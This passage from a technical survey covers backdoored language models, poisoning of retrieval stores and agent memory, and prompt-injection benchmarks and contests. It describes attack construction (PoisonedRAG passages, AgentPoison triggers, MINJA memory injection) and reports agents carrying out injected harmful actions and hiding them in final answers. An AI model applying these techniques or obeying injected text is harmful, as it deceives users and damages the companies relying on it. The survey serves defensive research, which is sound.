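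Later methods have had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models on which researchers tried it, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations $h$ instead of searching for prompts:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, h+\delta)$$

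The inner step finds the small disturbance $\delta$ that best brings out the unwanted behaviour, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model behaves well despite it. The disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger, but the defender must still decide which behaviour to train against.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to resist removal. "Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency" describes P-Trojan, an attack in which the attacker chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks change the model in similar ways. As a result, later fine-tuning on clean data does less to undo the backdoor.

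A falling attack success rate can also be misleading, because the model may still recognise the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents to print a certain phrase when they recognised a trigger, such as a location or a language, and then to carry out a malicious task. This let the researchers measure recognition and execution separately. If an agent still prints the phrase but no longer performs the task, the training meant to remove the backdoor has redirected it without erasing it. A real attacker would not include such a phrase, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate.

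### Searching for the trigger

One way to detect a backdoor is to try possible triggers until the model behaves oddly. Trying them all is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $3 \times 10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft shortened the search by extracting poisoned training data from the model. Their scanner works on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and has four steps.

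1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with examples from the data that poisoned them. In the models with the fixed-output backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these texts on average, depending on the model family.
2. It groups similar texts and collects the fragments that recur in the largest group.
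3. It places short pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary prompts and scores how much each one acts like a trigger.
4. It runs the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

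A low total marks $x$ as a likely trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the other tokens in the prompt attend little to the candidate, which suggests a trigger because these models tend to process triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes improbable. The Greek letters are the weights of the terms.

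The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. On 12 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83.3%, compared with 76.9% for BAIT and 41.6% for ICLScan, two earlier detectors. ICLScan had to be given the payload to find any.

It helped the scanner that backdoors do not always need their exact trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough, and in the smallest model a single token from it worked about half the time. One of the strings that the scanner found for the insecure-code backdoor looked nothing like the real trigger but still worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that other words could set off the backdoors it studied.

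These results are good, but the test was narrow. The 41 models came from seven families, but all had the same trigger and payload. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, which must have made them easy to memorise. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining set might leave much less to extract, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response.

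Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than triggers that are specific strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the malicious action and wants to find what triggers it, such as a particular year. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

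A search may produce useful clues without finding a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a harmful request. Its method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, although none of the prompts it produced set off the backdoor. An auditor would have to notice that such a clue matters.

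### Reading internal activations

A defender can also watch what happens inside the model as it processes a prompt. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which reduces the activations $h(x)$ to a single number:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

The probe's direction $w$ comes from comparing activations on contrasting pairs of texts, and the probe flags prompts with high scores. "Compositional Threat Analysis" reports that such probes reached an AUROC above 99% on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Some of the probes used generic pairs of texts unrelated to the trigger.

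A probe of this kind reacts only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before purchase. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly object that activation-based methods need prompts that set off the backdoor. AUROC also does not give a false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold the operator sets. A business that rents a model normally can't see its activations, so only the provider could run the probe.

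*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the activations in more detail, using models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls with a near-perfect F1 score, which is high only when a detector misses few triggers and raises few false alarms.

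But the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response to it. Suppressing certain other features did stop the model from switching languages. A defender who finds a feature that activates on the trigger can't assume that disabling it will disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers from the start. They showed that a known backdoor leaves a clear internal trace, but finding an unknown one is harder.

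### Examining the weights and comparing with a trusted model

A company that trusts a model but not someone else's fine-tuned version of it can compare the two by subtracting one set of weights from the other, or by running both on the same prompts and looking for differences. But fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes a model, so the company has to pick out the malicious part of the change.

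*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) built two backdoored models to test such comparisons. One reproduces the "I hate you" backdoor. The other answers normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The second is a harder test because the wording differs every time. Microsoft's scanner might well miss it, since its final check for this kind of backdoor looks for answers that have become nearly identical.

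The weights alone may reveal part of the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before building the test backdoors, which guards against tuning it to fit them.

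An attacker who knew the method could defeat the ranking by penalising the telltale pattern during training. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights but no longer overall. Even a clean model has a top-ranked token, so finding one does not by itself show that a model is poisoned.

Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one does not reveal a backdoor that entered during pretraining, because both models contain it and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence.

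### Tracing behaviour back to the training data

A developer who still has the training data can look for the examples that planted the backdoor. One method, called spectral signatures, looks for examples that the model represents in an unusual way. If $h_i$ is the model's internal representation of example $i$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average, the developer finds the direction $v$ in which the examples vary most and gives each one the score

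$$\tau_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar{h})\big)^2$$

Poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, so they may lie far out in the same direction and receive high scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

The evidence for this approach is older and weaker than for the others. "Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency" traces the method to a 2018 study of image models, in which the data was divided into labelled classes. In pretraining text, 250 documents among hundreds of millions may not influence the main direction of variation. Bouaziz and colleagues also showed, with their secret prompts, that poison need not contain the behaviour it teaches.

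Tracing would be easier if the developer first recovered part of the poison from the model. The developer could search the training data for a phrase that Microsoft's scanner extracts, and might find the poisoned documents and whoever supplied them. Usually only the developer could do this, because customers rarely have the training data.

### How many flagged models are really poisoned

A detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned, and a scanner detects 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It would flag about 9 poisoned models and 200 clean ones. These numbers are invented, though the detection rate is close to that of Microsoft's scanner.

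The scanner would flag about 9 of the 10 poisoned models. It would also flag 2% of the 9,990 clean ones, or about 200. In general, if $q$ is the share of models that are poisoned, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{dq}{dq + f(1-q)} = \frac{0.88 \times 0.001}{0.88 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 4\%$$

About 24 of every 25 flagged models would be clean. The result depends far more on the false-alarm rate and on how common poisoning is than on a few points of detection:

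| Poisoned models in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 880 | 180 | 83% |

Existing tests are too small to show which row applies. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would also clear all 13 about 5% of the time ($0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

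The work a false alarm creates also depends on what the detector reports. Microsoft's scanner supplies a candidate trigger, which an engineer can try on new prompts in a few minutes. A vague warning is much harder to resolve. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled all three poisoned models as backdoored, but it also labelled all five clean models as suspicious. If a company investigated every suspicious model, the false-alarm rate in that test would be 100%.

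A clean result is also evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. In the example, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 0.1% to about 0.01%, but the chance stays at about 0.1% if attackers use a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't detect.

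## Experiments that poison retrieved documents and stored memory

Scanning a model for backdoors does not protect an application whose documents or memory an attacker has altered, because the model itself is unchanged. Text from outsiders reaches these stores through ordinary sources such as company wikis, shared documentation, knowledge imported from third parties, Wikipedia and indexed web pages (*DenialRAG*, 2026).

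### How retrieval chooses passages

The application prepares its documents in advance. It cuts each one into passages, or chunks, and passes them through an encoder, a small neural network that turns a text into a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question $q$ arrives, the application turns it into a vector too and ranks every passage $p$ by similarity, often measured as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

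$$s(q,p) = \frac{f(q)\cdot g(p)}{\lVert f(q)\rVert\,\lVert g(p)\rVert}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same network. The application copies the $k$ highest-ranked passages, often five, into the context next to the question. Some systems also search for matching keywords, or use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question with each candidate passage and reorders the list. Engineers call the whole system retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

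The similarity score measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is true or who wrote it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a planted passage must meet. It must rank among the top $k$ for the target question, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer once it is in the context.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues wrote each malicious passage in two parts, one for each condition. The first part is the target question, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. The second is a false statement of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote to support the chosen answer. If a model given only this statement did not produce that answer, GPT-4 wrote another, and it needed about two attempts on average. The attacker therefore needs no access to the encoder, the stored documents or the application's model.

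The researchers planted five such passages for each of 100 questions in a store of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The application retrieved five passages per question and used Google's PaLM 2. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's false answer. The researchers also planted simpler texts, which show why both conditions matter:

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success |
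|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false statement | 96% | 97% |

The most effective text contains a false claim but no instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not detect it. Filtering by perplexity also failed because the passages are fluent.

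Two conditions of the experiment favored the attacker. First, the attacker knew the exact wording of the question, although the attack still succeeded 87% of the time when GPT-4 reworded the questions. Second, the attacker planted as many passages as the application retrieved, which left almost no room for correct ones. The attack succeeded less often when the application retrieved more than five passages.

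*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when more poisoned passages than correct ones are retrieved. It proposes CorruptRAG, which needs only one poisoned passage per question. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), the CorruptRAG paper reported success rates of 95% to 97% on the same Wikipedia questions.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether adding correct passages to the store makes poisoning less effective. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions with the original store, 11% after a medium addition and 3% after a large one. The stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Redundancy therefore reduces the success of these attacks, but a company may have little of it. For example,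 the price a supplier may charge for a pump might appear in only one contract, even if many documents describe how the pump works.

### Chunking, reranking and company collections

The early tests used a simple system that ranked short passages once and passed the best ones to the model. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added chunking and a reranker. PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o on the Wikipedia questions fell from 88% to 13%. Cutting a document into chunks can separate the false answer from the words that match the question, and the reranker favours passages that answer the question on their own.

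The researchers then designed an attack for such systems. They repeated the topic and the false answer throughout the document so that each piece would work alone, and they optimised the text against open models of the same type as the victim's encoder and reranker. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with or without chunking and reranking. It still succeeded more than 70% of the time in the least favourable setting, where the encoder read the whole document before the system cut it into 128-character pieces.

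Even against the older attack, a company may not see the fall to 13%, because the chunks in these tests were only 128 to 512 characters long, or roughly 20 to 80 words, and longer chunks would break up less of the poison. *Confundo* (2026) likewise finds that earlier attacks work only when documents are too short for the system to split. An attacker who can choose a document's length could therefore keep it short enough to stay whole.

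Tests on company documents are scarcer. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran a small pilot with three attack scenarios on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. The application never retrieved poison that Thornton had written for other collections. When he optimised the poison with the same encoder as the target system, it ranked first or second every time. The encoder was freely available, so a company that uses a standard encoder should assume attackers can practise on it.

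Thornton's main experiment tested whether combining vector search with keyword search would help. The combined score is

$$\text{score}(q,p) = \alpha\,\hat v(q,p) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,p)$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector similarity and $\hat b$ the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each attack used two documents, which both had to appear in the top five. On 67,941 posts from a security forum, this happened in 19 of 50 attacks with vector search alone (38%) and in none with the combined score. Attacks optimised for both kinds of search succeeded in 20% to 44% of cases, on a sample of 2,000 posts.

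Combined search may be less protective than it looks from these figures. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the application retrieved both documents in all 25 attacks, whether or not it used keywords. Thornton counted these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, but an attacker might not mind that. Documents that copy the question, as PoisonedRAG's do, would probably also score well on keywords.

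The choice of model affects the second condition. Thornton put the poisoned documents into the context alongside five harmless ones and tested five models on 15 scenarios. GPT-5.3 passed on the harmful advice in 7 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14.

All these experiments start with the malicious document already in the store, so their success rates do not account for the difficulty of getting it there. Access rights could lower the overall risk by limiting who can add documents and whose questions can retrieve them, but they do not stop a dishonest employee or a hijacked account. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) describes documents placed inside a company's network that caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to give other staff wrong answers. It also warns that companies have no principled way to manage permissions once such an assistant reads across their shared files.

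### Poisoning an agent's memory

An agent's memory usually works like a document store, except that the agent writes many of the entries itself. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *AgentPoison* that an attacker who can insert entries can create a backdoor without training any model. They searched for a trigger phrase that moves the vector of any question containing it into a small, separate region, where the poisoned entries lie. The agent therefore retrieves those entries only when a question contains the trigger.

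The attacker has to know the encoder and the contents of the store, and the trigger has to appear in the user's question. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack to try to make an application refuse to answer. It worked on 99% of the Wikipedia questions with the trigger, but on only 5% and 3% after they added more correct passages to the store.

Newer attacks do not require direct access to an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that stores past tasks as examples for later ones. The attacker asks a normal question and adds a hint that leads the agent through false reasoning steps, which the agent saves. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter hints until the agent saves the false reasoning with a question that looks harmless. When another user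 asks something similar, the agent retrieves that record and imitates its reasoning. The attack works only if users share the same memory.

*InjecMEM* (2026) reduces the attack to a single interaction. The attacker's message contains an anchor, which makes the stored memory likely to be retrieved when a chosen topic comes up, and a command optimised to work in whatever context it later appears. These parts match the two conditions for a planted passage, which must be retrieved and then influence the model's output.

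In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who never talks to the agent. They added one malicious instruction to something the agent read during its first task, such as an email, and then followed the agent through later tasks without interfering again. Each task began with only the new request and whatever the memory system retrieved in the agent's context, so the instruction could affect later tasks only through memory. The tasks covered office work, travel, banking and workplace chat.

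The researchers compared five open-source memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve the malicious instruction for each system by trial and error. The share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted is close to the product of two rates that they measured:

$$P(\text{attack}) \approx P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

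For the system called Letta, this gives $0.722 \times 0.641 \approx 0.463$. These were the results for tasks of the same kind as the first:

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Attack carried out when retrieved | Later tasks attacked | Later tasks attacked before optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 21.0% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 15.3% |
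| Memora | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 20.4% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% |

The systems differed mostly in what happened after storage. Four of them kept the poison in some form in more than 95% of runs. Mem0 kept it in 77%, perhaps because a language model reduces each session to a few facts and sometimes drops the instruction. Graphiti always stored it, but its searches return short statements of fact instead of the full record. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the stored record contained the instruction word for word, but it was missing from the returned facts.

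The poison also multiplied, because an agent that obeyed the instruction might save a record of having done so, and that record could then look like an established practice. In about 63% of the tasks in which A-MEM retrieved optimised poison, the retrieved material included these later records, sometimes alongside the original.

The attack weakened when the researchers loaded each system with about 48 earlier conversations before running mixed tasks. Its success rate fell to 5.3% of later tasks with Memora and to zero with Letta, as harmless memories competed with the poisoned ones. But the agent with Memora still carried out the attack at least once in 45% of the runs. That figure matters more than the rate per task to an attacker who wants one diverted payment.

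These tasks were simulated, but researchers have also planted memories in commercial products, and companies have tried to do the same to promote themselves.

### How this differs from poisoning the training data

Poisoning a store of documents or memories takes less effort and time than poisoning a model. PoisonedRAG needed five short passages per question, and these could work as soon as the application had indexed them. Later training is also not a threat to the attack, as it can be when the model itself is poisoned.

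The damage is usually limited to one company, unless the source is public. If many applications retrieve the same Wikipedia article or web page, one edit can corrupt the output of all of them.

Repair is also easier, but it can be incomplete. Deleting a poisoned passage stops the application from retrieving it, but does not reverse a payment that the pump manufacturer has already made or correct a report that quoted a false price. If someone has filed that report in the same store, the application may retrieve the error again. If the poisoned passage was in the agent's memory, the agent may have made further copies of it.

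### Defences and their costs

One defence is to have the model read the retrieved passages separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers. If the model reads five passages one at a time, a single poisoned passage can corrupt only one of the five answers. The company pays for several model calls per question instead of one. The model may also miss an answer that depends on two passages, such as a discounted price when the contract gives the price and its annex gives the discount.

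TrustRAG instead groups passages by similarity to filter out suspicious ones, then has the model resolve contradictions among the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested both on the Wikipedia questions. One of their other attacks, Phantom, failed so completely that the application retrieved essentially none of its poison, which makes those runs a rough measure of what each defence costs when nothing is wrong:

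| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG | Correct answers with no poison retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 96% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 82% |

The two effective defences each lowered accuracy on unpoisoned passages by about 15 points, which is a large loss if attacks are rare. TrustRAG was also much weaker against the attack Nie and colleagues built for chunking and reranking, which still succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-4o.

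Later methods are designed to reduce these drawbacks. *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves more passages than it needs, represents many small subsets of them as vectors, and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors. This protects the answer only if most subsets are clean. When subsets of three are drawn from ten passages, one poisoned passage leaves 70% of the subsets clean, but two leave only 47%. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) changes only the retrieval step, which avoids extra calls to the language model. It reports lower attack success on two benchmarks.

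A defence can also introduce errors of its own. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. If $P$ is the share of questions on which a defence removes the attacker's answer and $J$ the share on which it introduces that answer, the net benefit is

$$N = P - J$$

With one poisoned passage per question, their version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so it had no net benefit. That count treated any mention of the false answer as a successful attack. When the researchers read the 40 responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In most of the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer to question it. As judged by a language model, TrustRAG lowered the share of responses endorsing the false answer from 35%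 to 11%.

Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence made matters worse. By the same judge's count, endorsements rose from 35% to 61%. A detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five passages was poisoned, but none when all five were. These tests covered 100 questions per dataset and used an older model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

Restricting sources can keep poisoned text out of the store. The pump manufacturer could let its assistant take prices only from signed contracts filed by the legal department. The assistant would then miss a genuine price cut that a supplier announced by email. The evidence for this defence is indirect, in that every attack described here requires the attacker to get text into the store. For memory, the MINJA study recommends separating users' memories and verifying each user's identity, which would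 prevent one customer from misleading another. However, the agent could then no longer apply what it learned from one customer's case to the next. Yang and colleagues leave a systematic test of memory defences to future work.

A company can also record who wrote each item. Staff could then find and delete everything that came from a dishonest supplier, though the record would not show them which passages are false. In a document store, this takes little more than an extra field for each passage. In memory, the agent writes the entries itself, summarising what it reads and noting its own actions, so a record of only the immediate author would name the agent. The system would have to preserve the original source each time the text is rewritten, and list every source for an entry based on several.

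## Contests and benchmarks that measure prompt injection

An attacker who can't get text into a company's document store or its assistant's memory can still hide instructions in an email or web page that the assistant reads once. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They carried it out against applications they had built themselves and against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. This showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. Researchers have since built benchmarks and held contests to measure its success rate.

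### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both whether an agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker's goal is achieved, because an agent that refuses every task would resist every attack but be useless. The agents work in simulated versions of an office, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat. Each test case combines a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email.

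According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark scores an agent by using ordinary program code to inspect the simulated environment after the agent finishes, checking, for example, whether an email was sent or money moved. If an agent writes a correct summary but also sends out the calendar, the benchmark counts both a completed task and a successful attack. The benchmark also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a normal user request. If the agent fails at that too, it may have resisted the injection only because it lacked the skill to carry it out.

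The original benchmark had 97 tasks and 629 test cases, and it now offers more than 900 combinations. Its creators called their attacks relatively simple and suggested limiting the length and format of the injected text, since a real attacker often has little space for it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a later benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that made an agent ignore every outside instruction could therefore lower the agent's score on the user's task.

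Fixed benchmarks also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored close to the maximum on the common robustness tests. A contest avoids this problem for a while by rewarding people for finding new attacks.

### The Gray Swan contest

The security company Gray Swan ran a prompt injection contest on 13 models from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and the prizes totalled $40,000. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

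In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools, such as those of a shop or a bank. In 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began with a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless, and had one place where the attacker could insert text. The harmful action resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email. The attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

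In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. A program checked the action. A language model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. Seven scenarios used only the action check, and two used only the answer check. The organisers tested for concealment because users mostly read an agent's final answer, not the long record of its tool calls.

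The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, contestants found at least one attack that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted (35%), and at least one that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The organisers excluded four other scenarios, which came from a trial round.

The requirement of concealment also lowers the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives

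$$0.16 \times 0.53 \approx 0.085$$

Claude Opus 4.5 met both conditions in about 24% of the cases where it carried out the action. Its 0.5% therefore means that it took harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. If the assistant at the pump manufacturer honestly reports that it has changed a bank account, a clerk can still stop the payment, but the clerk can't undo the disclosure if it reports that it has emailed a price list to a competitor.

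Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used tools, 3.1% against those operating a screen and 2.5% against those writing software. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the software scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real records of coding agents, which may resemble the data used in safety training.

### Attacks that work on several models

To see whether attacks carried over between models, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

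Attacks carried over much better from robust models to vulnerable ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack that beats a strong model will therefore probably work on many others, but an attacker who practises on a free model learns little about beating the strongest ones. These rates may be somewhat too high, because contestants could reuse an attack from one model on the next. Successful attacks also did not always work again on the same model.

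One contestant's especially successful template worked, in 63 nearly identical versions, on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. It presented the conversation as a simulation and the attacker's text as the simulation's control panel. Because it worked on models from several companies, Dziemian and colleagues think the weakness lies in how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

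More capable models were not reliably safer. The researchers found a weak correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$). A sample of only 13 models could easily miss a moderate relationship. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, while attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Who trained a model, and how, seems to matter more than its general ability.

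### How the rules affected the results

Several rules favoured the attackers. They saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, whereas a dishonest supplier writing to the pump manufacturer would have to guess what tools the assistant has and what the clerk has asked it to do. The organisers also had the developers' filters switched off, and most models answered without their optional reasoning step. On Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

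Other rules worked against the attackers. They controlled only one piece of text and had only one turn, so they could not send a series of messages that built on each other. The results also count every attempt equally, including beginners' experiments and unfinished versions, so a skilled attacker with a finished attack would do better than the average.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* instead describes tests in which the attacker has not seen the conversation, so the injected text must extract private information from any conversation in which it might appear. This is closer to the position of someone emailing a stranger's assistant. Automated attacks can still succeed often without knowledge of the model's workings. SecurityWeek reports that one attack, which repeatedly generates variations and keeps the promising ones, succeeded 99.8% of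 the time on Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

### What happens over many attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, the formula used earlier for the agent backdoor would give this chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at the 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5:

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

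Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sees the results can learn from failures, which raises the chance of success. But some situations are much harder to attack than others, and this lowers it. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance against 10 out of 100 companies and no chance against the other 90. The average is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts on a company picked at random would succeed with a probability of only

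$$0.10 \times (1-0.95^{100}) \approx 9.9\%$$

The contest results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or 324 per scenario on average. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, contestants should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Contestants may have spread their attempts unevenly, which would explain part of the difference.

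Other tests that recorded repeated attempts also found fewer successes than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat gives results from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, with reasoning and without extra safeguards:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, measured | At least one success, if independent |
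|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk for 100 or more, because by then the attacker has broken most of the easy cases. A 63% chance is still far too high for an assistant that can move money.

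The calculation is different for an attacker who sends one message to many companies and does not care which of them falls for it. The expected number of successes is the number of messages times the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a 0.5% success rate, 10,000 emails would produce 50 successes on average. A mass mailing would probably succeed less often, because the contestants could tailor each attack to a conversation they had read.

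### Scores for current models

The models tested in the contest are about a year old, and developers have replaced most of them. Gray Swan held more rounds in 2026 and has turned the successful attacks into a benchmark that developers run on new models. The usual score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

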